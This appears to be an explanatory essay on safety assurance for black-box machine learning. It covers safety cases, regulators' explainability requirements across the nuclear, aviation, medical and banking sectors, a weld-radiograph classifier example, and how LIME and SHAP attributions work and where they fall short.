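# Explainability in AI Safety Assurance and Counterfactual Testing of Black-Box Models

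## Safety cases and black-box models

Companies that run nuclear plants, build aircraft or sell medical devices have to show that there are good grounds to believe a new system will behave safely before anyone depends on it. Engineers use the term "assurance" for both justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being safe enough for its use, and the work of producing that confidence. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in this sense. An engineer's confidence in a system, even if correct, is not assurance unless other people can examine the grounds for it.

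Machine learning makes safety assurance harder because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote, and nobody can tell from its millions of internal numbers why it gave a particular answer. One response is to look for ways to explain the network's decisions to people. Another is counterfactual testing, in which a tester changes one thing in an input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the output changes as it should, without examining the network's internals. How useful either approach is depends on what assurance requires, and in high-hazard industries assurance usually takes the form of a safety case.

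### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees safety at nuclear sites in the UK. *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. A safety case is a set of documents, usually headed by one overall report. The company with the legal duties owns it and must use it to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

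The guide distinguishes claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the company can show to be true with appropriate confidence. ONR gives the example that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It is easy to leave out, because a long test report can seem to prove the claim on its own.

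*Annexe 5*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies the same scheme of claims, arguments and evidence to AI systems generally. In its short example, the claim is that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that the developers trained it on distorted and deliberately misleading inputs to model harsh conditions, and the evidence is documentation of that training. The documentation establishes only that the training took place. That the training worked is a further claim, which needs test results. The ICO allows for this by letting a claim rest on subordinate claims, each with its own argument and evidence, through as many levels as the case needs.

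### A classifier for weld radiographs

Radiographers at nuclear sites X-ray welds and search the films for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion (places where the metal did not join), because a bad weld can leak radioactive material. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026), a report on workshops where regulators and companies worked through possible uses of AI, describes a proposal to have machine learning read the films first. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station, provided the use case. One trained component would sort films into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would rate each defect as actionable or acceptable. A qualified radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect and check the cleared films only periodically. The report estimates the benefit at roughly £20 million for a typical new-build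 project, and carries a disclaimer that it is not a formal regulatory position.

The running example is a simplified version of this system. A single classifier either clears a film or flags a defect, and a radiographer checks every flagged film but only a sample of the cleared ones. The performance target, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects at 95% confidence, comes from the ONR report and is also the current industry standard. All other figures for the example, here and later, are illustrative, and neither ONR nor the companies measured them.

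The 90% in the target refers to the share of all films with an actionable defect that the classifier would flag. Testers cannot observe that share directly because they only ever have a finite number of films. The 95% sets how strong the evidence from the test must be. A classifier whose true detection rate was only 90% should have less than a 5% chance of doing as well. If the classifier flags all 29 of 29 defective films, it meets the target, because a classifier with a true rate of 90% would do this with probability 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. With 28 out of 28, the probability is 5.2%, which just fails. To allow for one miss, the testers need 46 defective films. These calculations assume that the test films are independent of one another and representative of future films.

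The target also doesn't limit how many defective welds are missed. If 20 of 1,000 films show actionable defects, a classifier with 90% detection flags 18 and clears 2. If the radiographer samples one cleared film in twenty, each of those two has a 95% chance of going unseen. With 100 defective welds, the classifier would clear 10 and still meet its target, so the number missed depends on the quality of the welding as well as on the classifier. The target doesn't cover false alarms either, where the classifier flags a sound weld and creates unnecessary work. The companies trained and tested their models only on images of defects, with no "normal" images, so their tests could measure missed defects but not false alarms on sound welds. A missed defect wouldn't necessarily cause a leak, and ONR describes the system as one part of a defence in depth, in which several independent protections would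 have to fail one after another before anyone came to harm.

Participants in the ONR workshops built mock assurance cases on three key claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them initially, and that it will meet them in the future. With those claims as the middle level, a fragment of a safety case for the weld classifier could look like this:

- Top claim: the classifier can make the first reading of weld films at this plant without an unacceptable risk that a defective weld enters service.
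  - Supporting claim: the requirements for the classifier are sufficiently defined.
  - Supporting claim: the classifier meets those requirements when it enters service, including 90% detection at 95% confidence.
    - Argument: the test films are representative of the films that this plant will produce, and the developers kept them out of training, so the count of detections is a fair guide to performance in service.
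    - Evidence: a test record showing that the classifier flagged 45 of 46 films with actionable defects; laboratory examination of the same welds, confirming the defects; a log of the films that the developers used for training.
  - Supporting claim: the classifier will go on meeting its requirements as welds, equipment and procedures change.

The fragment's arithmetic is fine, but a sceptical inspector would probably question the word "representative". ONR points out that careful manufacturing produces few defects, so developers who are short of examples may consider using films from other applications or synthetic ones. They then have to argue that a network tested on such films will do as well on real welds at this plant.

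### What breaks when behaviour comes from data

Engineers have an established way to fill in the lower levels of a safety case for conventional software. For example, the software might have to close a valve if the pressure stays above 12 bar for two seconds. A designer assigns this requirement to a module, a programmer writes a comparison and a timer, a colleague reviews the code, and a tester tries 11.9 bar, 12.1 bar and a spike that lasts one second. Each step leaves a record that refers to the previous step, so an inspector can trace the requirement forward to its test or a failed test back to the faulty line of code.

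Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a safety consultancy under contract to ONR, lists what this method assumes: a complete statement of what the software should do, design documents people can inspect, and faults they can find and remove. Learned behaviour undermines all of these assumptions.

Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, which films show an actionable defect. Adelard observes that if someone could specify the right output for every possible input, they could probably build the system without AI. Developers instead write a broad requirement ("flag actionable defects") and radiographers label a collection of films, which becomes the specification that drives the system's behaviour. The collection may not match the requirement. For example, if the requirement covers thick pipes but the collection contains only films of thin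 ones, a reviewer who reads only the requirement will miss the gap.

Reviewers also cannot trace a trained network's behaviour back to design decisions. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs match the labels, and no designer decides that a particular number should represent a pore. The training program is ordinary software, so reviewers can still check it with standard analysis tools. But even if they find no faults in it, they still won't know how the trained network will treat a given film.

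The classifier is also harder to repair than the valve software. When the valve software fails a test, a programmer corrects one comparison and can show what else the correction affects. When the classifier misses a wormhole, the developers add films and retrain it. Retraining can change its response to every film, including those it used to get right, so they have to repeat all the testing.

Tests of a neural network also support weaker conclusions than tests of readable code. If the code passes a test at 12.1 bar, that is good evidence that it will work at 13 bar, because a reviewer can see that it makes a single comparison. A network's outputs can jump between inputs that look alike, so correct results on two similar films are weak evidence about a third between them. Testing every possible film is infeasible, because the number of possible images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 shades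 of grey has about 2.4 million digits.

These difficulties affect both parts of the justification that UK nuclear practice expects for computer-based systems: evidence of excellent production, from first specification to final commissioning, and an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard considers it more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random, even though they are systematic in principle. The weld target already follows this approach, since it is stated as a rate. Nobody would accept a target of that kind for the comparison in the valve software. Adelard also doubts that, in many cases, any amount of testing could build the confidence that engineers expect of conventional software.

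That judgement covers AI components in general, and the weld classifier is an easy case. It does one task and stops learning before it enters service. ONR notes that validation can be less onerous for such a model, since a person can check the result against the same radiograph. The proposal loses much of this advantage, because its saving comes from radiographers not looking at most of the cleared films.

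### Black boxes, explainability and interpretability

A person can observe a black-box model's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The weld system is a black box even to its developers, who are building it in-house and will have every number in it. McDermid and colleagues explain that such models are often too complex to inspect directly, and that even if someone could inspect one, its structure might not match the features people use to make the same decision. They mention image classifiers that go wrong when someone adds noise to a picture, even though the noise is too faint for a person to notice.

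Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, though regulators define it differently. Interpretability is narrower and concerns how well a person can understand the way the model itself generates its prediction. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, which causes problems because a model can be somewhat explainable but barely interpretable. For example, a rule that flags any film with a dark spot wider than two millimetres is interpretable because anybody can apply it by hand, and the rule and the measurement together explain each decision. Nobody can follow a neural network with millions of parameters in this way, but its developers may still be able to provide some kind of explanation for each film.

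They do so with a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after the model is trained. For the weld classifier, it might be a heat map laid over the film, with the brightest colours on the regions that counted most towards the result, by the method's calculation. "Post-hoc" means after training, so the radiographer could see the heat map at the same time as the classifier's decision. The heat map does not make the network itself any less of a black box, and it matters for assurance that the map comes from a second piece of software with its own assumptions and that such methods are often approximations.

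When an inspector asks a radiographer to explain a decision, the inspector usually wants reasons that justify it, such as that a mark is a scratch on the film and the weld beneath it is sound. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe what influenced a prediction, and may show something of how it came about, but do not supply reasons that justify it. A heat map can show that a region influenced the prediction, but whether it should have is a question for the people who chose the data and trained the model.

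### This film and the next one

A regulator examining the weld classifier asks why it cleared this film and whether it will clear the next one correctly.

The two questions are different, though they sound alike. An investigator would ask the first after a leak, about a single event that has already happened. The natural answer is what McDermid and colleagues call a local explanation, one that relates to a single prediction. The second comes up before the plant has permission to rely on the classifier, and concerns films that nobody has taken yet. A global explanation, one that describes the model as a whole, might help answer it, but so might a test record that doesn't explain the model at all.

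One can answer either question without making progress on the other. If the test films were representative, 45 detections in 46 defective films give the plant a statistical answer about future defects, but they do not explain why the classifier cleared any particular weld. Conversely, suppose the plant has a perfectly accurate explanation of one decision. The classifier cleared the film because it showed no dark round spots along the weld, and the weld was sound. In the next weld the metal has failed to fuse, which shows up on film as a thin straight line. This film has no round spots either, so the classifier wrongly clears it for the same reason.

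The explanation was still useful, because a radiographer who read it would have thought of lack of fusion at once and asked for more tests. A bad reason behind one decision is grounds for doubting the next, but a good reason is less useful to the regulator, because an explanation of one film can't establish that the classifier uses the same reason on other films or that the reason is sufficient for every kind of defect the plant might produce.

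## What regulators ask for and why it is hard to meet

Regulators of banks, medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants all ask for AI to be explainable, often without saying whether they want an account of one past decision or grounds for trusting future ones. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, compares several definitions. US agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, defines it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD's definition is that people affected by an outcome should be able to understand how the system reached it.

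The definitions differ partly because the explanations go to different people. A bank owes a rejected mortgage applicant a reason for its decision. A radiographer who works with the weld classifier needs to know when to rely on it. Before the plant relies on the classifier, an ONR inspector needs evidence that it will work on future films. Regulators use the word "explainability" when discussing all three.

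An explanation that meets one demand can be useless for another. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower. This gives her a clear reason that she can act on, but the bank's supervisor can't learn from it whether the model underestimates the risk of other mortgages. The supervisor might learn that by comparing the model's predictions with 50,000 past loans, but the comparison would be no use to the applicant.

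### Reasons for the people affected

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, a legal category that includes systems for assessing credit or selecting job applicants. The right applies when a decision has legal effects on a person, or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require the organisation to describe the model's internal workings.

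Article 86 excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as those in electricity supply. These components rarely make decisions about particular people, so there is usually nobody the operator would owe an explanation. The weld classifier makes decisions about welds, so Article 86 would not help an inspector assess it even if EU law applied at the plant.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe recent AI policies that require financial firms to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, explain simply how the model contributed to a decision, and offer a way to complain. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives a sample explanation for a car insurance premium: driving history had a 40% impact, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These add up to 90%, which leaves a tenth of the impact unexplained. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know why her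 premium is high, but a supervisor checking for unlawful discrimination would want to know what made up the rest.

### Information for the people using the system

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help to explain an output. The words "where applicable" seem to allow for systems that have no such features.

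Medical device regulators ask for something similar. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and Health Canada published non-binding joint guiding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They define explainability as the degree to which someone can explain a device's logic in a way that a person can understand. The principles ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance to the people concerned, and its logic "when available". A radiologist using a tumour detector should therefore learn which patients the manufacturer tested it on and how often it missed a tumour, even if nobody can explain why it marked a particular spot.

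Article 13 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 13 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety legislation. According to the National Law Review, the standalone group includes credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and the products include medical devices.

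Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't appear to change its start date, which is the Act's general one of 2 August 2026. The article's practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define this category are themselves in Chapter III.

Operators of hazardous equipment need to know how to read a system's output and when to overrule it. ONR ran a trial with the Environment Agency in 2023, before the workshops on weld films. *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* records that participants wanted operators to begin in a "spirit of distrust" and challenge the AI's output. Participants also expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. That would be difficult for an operator who cannot examine the system's reasoning,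 even if she has good reasons for her own judgement.

The same problem came up again at the 2026 workshops. ONR warns that too much trust in a system leads to errors and too little loses the benefits of automation. It recommends that operators learn what a system is for, how it fails and how uncertain its outputs are. Much of this is ordinary product information. If the developers trained the weld classifier only on films of thin pipes, saying so in the manual could help the radiographer more than a heat map on every film.

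### Evidence for approval

In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

The same paper lists questions for authorities to ask applicants. It places explanations under the human role, alongside alerts, override and training. Under safety impact and AI assurance, EASA suggests asking what validation evidence exists, whether it covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, how the developers selected and labelled their data, and whether the model performs well on new inputs. An applicant could answer all of these safety and assurance questions without explaining any of the model's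 outputs.

EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on an output without that check, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For the weld classifier, the evidence would have to be strongest for the films it clears, because radiographers check only a sample of them.

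The aviation rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of its Concept Paper on AI for ten weeks of consultation. The draft extends EASA's guidance to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The aviation publisher Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as planning a second notice to connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations.

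UK nuclear law sets goals and lets companies choose how to meet them. The company that wants to use the weld classifier must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and an explanation of the classifier counts only as far as it helps show this. ONR considers the goal-setting approach an advantage for new technology, because regimes built on detailed rules often have to wait for legislation and standards to mature. But nobody tells the company in advance how much explanation will be enough.

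Bank supervisors have worried about black-box models for longer than most regulators. Banks can, with their supervisor's approval, use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against losses. When the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first proposed allowing this for credit risk, it warned that a black box that bank staff poorly understood would give no confidence in the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues date that warning to 2001, well before banks had deep neural networks.

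### Banking rules that deep networks cannot meet

Model risk is the danger that a firm loses money or treats customers badly because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Only a few national authorities have written guidelines on managing this risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed those of Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US as they stood in September 2025. Most don't mention explainability, but firms would need a good deal of it to comply. Under many of them, directors should understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's theory, assumptions and logic, and independent validators have to judge whether the model is conceptually sound. Under the US guidance, business staff should also be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs don't seem to make sense.

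These requirements suit a simple credit-scoring formula, such as one that adds 12 points for each year in the same job and subtracts 30 for a missed payment. A validator can ask why the formula subtracts 30 points and check the answer against past defaults. A deep neural network has no such number for a validator to question, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that nobody can conclusively attribute its output to particular combinations of inputs. If supervisors read the rules strictly as requiring an explanation of how the model arrived at each outcome, a deep network can't meet them.

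Firms also have to apply the guidelines more intensively to riskier models, and complexity is one of the factors that raise a model's risk rating. The models that are hardest to explain therefore face the strictest demands for explanation, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe as somewhat ironic. Supervisors do have more reason to worry about a model that nobody understands, but this leaves firms least likely to get relief from the rules for the models that most need it.

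The Dutch financial authorities have pointed out a further difficulty with capital rules, which require banks' estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". An AI model sometimes produces an estimate that seems odd to an expert but turns out to be more accurate than the traditional one. A supervisor who applied the rule strictly would reject that estimate, and one who applied it leniently would need some other way to tell accurate but surprising estimates from mistakes.

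Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't want supervisors to abandon explainability. For critical decisions, they suggest that guidelines could require either inherently explainable models or sufficiently informative explanation techniques. Several techniques would probably be needed at once, because one may not provide enough information. Firms would set explainability standards for each type of use, with stricter ones where an error would have serious consequences or where the firm has to justify decisions to outsiders. Developers who chose a complex model would have to show how much better it performed than a simpler one across various scenarios.

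Their boldest proposal is a waiver for complex models that don't fully meet the explainability standard. A supervisor could grant it as long as the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would have to accept safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, continuous monitoring, more human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. If the model had a large potential impact, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using it as soon as someone found a relevant flaw.

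For capital calculations, the paper suggests that supervisors could confine complex models to certain types of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor. An output floor stops a bank from using its own model to reduce its capital requirement below a set share of what the standard method gives. The floor limits the harm a wrong model can do, whether or not anyone can explain the model.

The case for a waiver depends on complex models performing better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the view of Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. The case also depends on having a good measure of performance. A lender can compare its predictions with thousands of actual defaults within a few years, but a nuclear plant has very few serious failures to compare with predictions, so a waiver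 would be harder to justify there. The views in the paper are those of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues and don't commit any supervisor.

### Findings from the nuclear trials

The 2023 pilot tested how far a nuclear safety case could justify using AI in two applications. In one, AI helped inspect plant structures for defects. In the other, AI either controlled robotic arms inside a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material, or supervised a human controlling them.

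The participants discussed whether a safety case for the glovebox could quantify the reliability of the AI component. ONR/Environment Agency report that the group did not consider this possible at the time and thought such numbers could drive the wrong behaviours. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, which grades a safety function by how often it is allowed to fail, had also been unsuccessful. The pilot's findings come from a workshop and are not a formal regulatory position.

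The group's alternative was to set the AI component's probability of failure to 1 in the analysis if its failure could have significant consequences. For the glovebox, this would mean an enclosure strong enough to withstand any force the arms could exert in a fault. The safety case would then not depend on explaining the AI or counting its failures. Like the banks' output floor, the enclosure limits the damage from a system that nobody fully understands. The drawback is that a company has little to gain in safety terms from building a better AI, because the analysis assumes it will fail however well it works.

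The 90% detection target in the weld proposal of 2026 does not contradict this, because the weld classifier is an easier case and the target allows it to miss one defect in ten. The pilot report gives a similar detection rate, around 90%, for human inspectors of plant structures. Safety equipment often has to be far more reliable. Showing that a classifier misses no more than one defect in 1,000 would take 2,995 defective films without a single miss, by the same calculation that gave 29 films for the 90% target. Defective welds are too rare for a plant to collect that many easily.

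RegLab, an international project under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), ran a similar exercise on a hypothetical system that monitors plant data in real time and flags anomalies. About 30 regulators, plant operators, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. The project's first report appeared in 2026. Its main conclusion, as summarised in NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, is that explainable AI is essential for supporting a safety justification but insufficient on its own where the safety implications are high.

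Suppose a temperature sensor drifts and reads low. The monitoring system reports no anomaly and accurately explains that the temperature reading is within its normal range. The operator understands the explanation and agrees with it, but the plant is too hot. A separate calculation of how much heat the reactor should be producing might reveal the problem.

The participants asked for checks of this kind when they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they wanted diverse and redundant barriers, such as fixed rules or physics models to corroborate the AI's output. They also wanted independently verified data and tight boundaries to keep the system within its training conditions. NEA adds that AI systems should "show their working" with justifications that people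 can quantify and audit. These are informed people's judgements about a hypothetical system. Still, the group included both regulators and the companies they regulate, who might have been expected to disagree about how much evidence is enough.

The 2026 workshops in the UK were more encouraging. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals for reading weld films and characterising nuclear waste would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR based this finding on limited information, and whether either system can meet safety requirements will depend on its detailed design.

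It also reflects how little some of the designs relied on the AI. In one waste proposal, a model visually identifies specific items, a job that operators now do by hand. ONR puts the model's current detection performance at about 80%. The manual process makes no errors in assigning waste to categories, and the developers want to maintain that while working faster. A gamma detector without AI verifies the radioactivity of the items the model identifies. This check is useful without an explanation of the model's choices, but items the model misses would have to reach the detector some other way.

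According to ONR's summary of Adelard's research for the regulator, researchers have so far been unable to find suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but systems containing AI could be successfully deployed in a wide range of nuclear applications if used together with other technologies. ONR goes slightly further and sees signs that suitable system design may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

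Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes grading AI systems by how much a failure would affect safety and whether anyone would notice it. A failure with a minor effect on safety is low risk if ordinary monitoring would catch it and medium risk if not. A failure with a significant effect is medium risk if monitoring would catch it and high risk if not. The weld classifier's failures are hard to detect because a film it wrongly clears looks to plant staff like any other cleared film. Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of the grading because it may be hard to determine, especially for inputs unlike the training data. Little had changed on that point since the 2023 pilot.

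### Obstacles common to the regimes

Supervisors have no agreed threshold for rejecting a model as insufficiently explainable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete, and they expect that a supervisor asked whether a model is explainable will often answer "yes, to a certain extent". How much explainability is enough depends on the use and on who is judging, so two supervisors could review the same model and explanations and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

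Adelard notes that many organisations have issued principles for AI, usually including transparency and explainability, but that there is very little discussion of how to apply them when assuring a real system. It proposes turning each principle into claims and asking what evidence would support them. The claim "The weld classifier is explainable" is too vague to test, but testers could try out the claim "A radiographer can tell from the display which mark caused the classifier to flag the film" with twenty radiographers. Some cases will be harder to test. For example, Adelard asks whether the step-by-step reasoning that some AI models write out demonstrates the rationale for their decisions or only makes the process easier to trace.

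Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that most existing banking requirements don't distinguish between audiences for an explanation. They cite research suggesting that people can understand only up to about seven rules at a time. An explanation short enough for a customer will therefore leave out much of what a validator needs, and a complete one will be too long for the customer, and possibly the validator, to understand. If a requirement says only that a model must be explainable, a firm can satisfy it with whichever explanation is easiest to produce.

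Suppliers often don't disclose the relevant information. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The rules compared by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues handle this differently. US guidance accepts that a bank may have to rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the outputs). Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and requires firms to treat a bought-in model they don't fully understand as unfit for purpose.

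Nuclear companies remain legally accountable for safety, so they can't pass the problem back to the supplier. ONR expects that intellectual property issues may arise when a company asks a supplier for evidence about its AI components or training data. The weld classifier avoids most of these issues because the companies are building it in-house. A company that bought a similar product would have to agree on access to the evidence before signing the contract, while it still had some bargaining power.

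Evidence about a model may no longer hold once the model is updated. Some banking guidelines prescribe a process for changing a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a change when a model updates itself as new data arrive. The 2023 nuclear pilot recommended locking the algorithms and controlling every modification. It also advised companies moving a system to a new phase of operation to assume that the old training data were inadequate unless they could show otherwise. Adelard argues that a safety case for a system that keeps learning in service would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

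Repeating all the assurance work after every small update would be expensive, and ONR accepts that not every change needs complete revalidation. It wants companies to define how to judge which changes matter. The FDA has a more developed procedure for medical devices, set out in its 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. This works for changes the manufacturer can foresee and test, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to explain the model before or after the change.

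Regulators and companies are also short of people who can judge the evidence. Nuclear News reports that RegLab participants wanted AI developers to learn how nuclear plants operate and nuclear staff to become expert in the AI tools they adopt. ONR says the skills a nuclear company needs to be an informed buyer of AI are currently limited in the sector, and that regulators need the same combination of AI and plant knowledge. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect supervisors to find inherently interpretable models challenging, and the techniques for explaining black boxes even more challenging. An inspector who can't assess the method behind a heat map has to take the heat map on trust, which is not much better than taking the classifier on trust.

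## Whether safety assurance needs explanations

Pavlidis (2024), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, an analysis of the EU's AI Act, calls explainability a prerequisite for effective regulation. He argues that without clear explanations of how AI systems reach decisions, authorities have no way to ensure that the systems comply with the rules. Applied to safety, the case for requiring explanations has four premises:

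- A regulator should approve a system only if there are grounds to expect safe behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested.
- Test scores alone don't provide those grounds.
- Knowing why the model makes its decisions does provide them.
- Available methods can reveal why it makes them.

Even if all four are true, they show only that explanations are one way to justify approval. A regulator who requires an explanation for every approval also has to believe that nothing else could justify one.

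Almost everyone accepts that approval depends on how a system will handle untested inputs, since every film the weld classifier reads in service will be new. But the grounds for approval only have to cover the operating conditions, meaning the inputs and circumstances for which the company claims the system is safe. They also have to show that the whole system is safe, not necessarily its AI component. In the glovebox example, the enclosure keeps people safe whatever the AI does.

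### High scores for the wrong reasons

A model can do well in tests for reasons that won't hold in service. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the messages held out of training correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

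The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same headers, so a classifier could score well on them by using the shortcut. Something similar could happen with weld films. Suppose a plant re-examines suspicious welds with a second X-ray machine that prints its serial number in the corner of each film. A classifier could score well by flagging every film with that number, then fail at a plant with only one machine.

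This is good evidence that a high test score isn't enough, and it shows that an explanation can reveal a problem that the score doesn't. But a test on messages without headers would probably have exposed the problem too, so this doesn't show that an explanation was necessary. Someone would have had to think of removing the headers, though, and the explanation made that idea obvious.

It's less clear that knowing the reason for a decision gives grounds for approval. As the round spots and the missed lack of fusion showed, the reason behind one decision may not be good enough for the next film. Whether it is good enough throughout the operating conditions depends on the welds, so an engineer would need laboratory results to find out.

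### How LIME and SHAP work

Feature attribution is the most common kind of post-hoc explanation. It gives each input feature a number for how much that feature contributed to one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known methods, in the same paper as the newsgroup example.

To explain a decision about a weld film, LIME divides the film into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes thousands of copies with different patches greyed out at random, runs the classifier on each copy and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, in which every visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The fit minimises L + Ω, where L is the squared error between the formula and the classifier, weighted towards copies that are more like the original film, and Ω is a penalty for using too many patches.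 The patches with the largest amounts become the explanation.

The highlighted patches therefore describe the formula, and they describe the classifier only as far as the formula imitates it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the model completely. They aim for a formula that is accurate near the input being explained, and warn that none may exist if the model behaves too irregularly there.

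*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the classifier gives a film a defect score of 0.9, and that only a dark spot and the serial number in the corner matter. The score would be 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with only the spot and 0.3 with only the serial number. Adding the spot first raises the score by 0.4, and adding it after the serial number raises it by 0.6, so the spot's Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The serial number adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1.

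With M features, the calculation averages over every order in which someone could add them. For feature i, this gives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f is the model's output when only those features are present. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up contributions, only this one has three particular properties. The contributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more.

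The proof doesn't define what it means for a feature to be missing. Software can't delete a region of a film, so it has to fill the region with something else. If it paints the region black, the result may look like a large pore. The score then stays high without the original spot, so the spot gets little credit for a decision it caused. *LIMEtree* (2020) found this kind of problem when it re-examined a LIME explanation of a photograph of a husky in snow. LIME had replaced patches of snow with their average colour, which was off-white and still looked like snow.

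Tabular data presents a related problem. To estimate Shapley values, SHAP software commonly fills in missing features with values from other records, as if the features were independent of one another. It may then run a credit model on a 22-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. The model's output affects the explanation even though no such applicant exists. Slack and colleagues, cited in Patel's *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), showed that developers could exploit this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. This matters to a regulator who receives explanations from the company seeking approval.

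### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Better methods could fix only some of these faults. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. He proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the short program for the explanation would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

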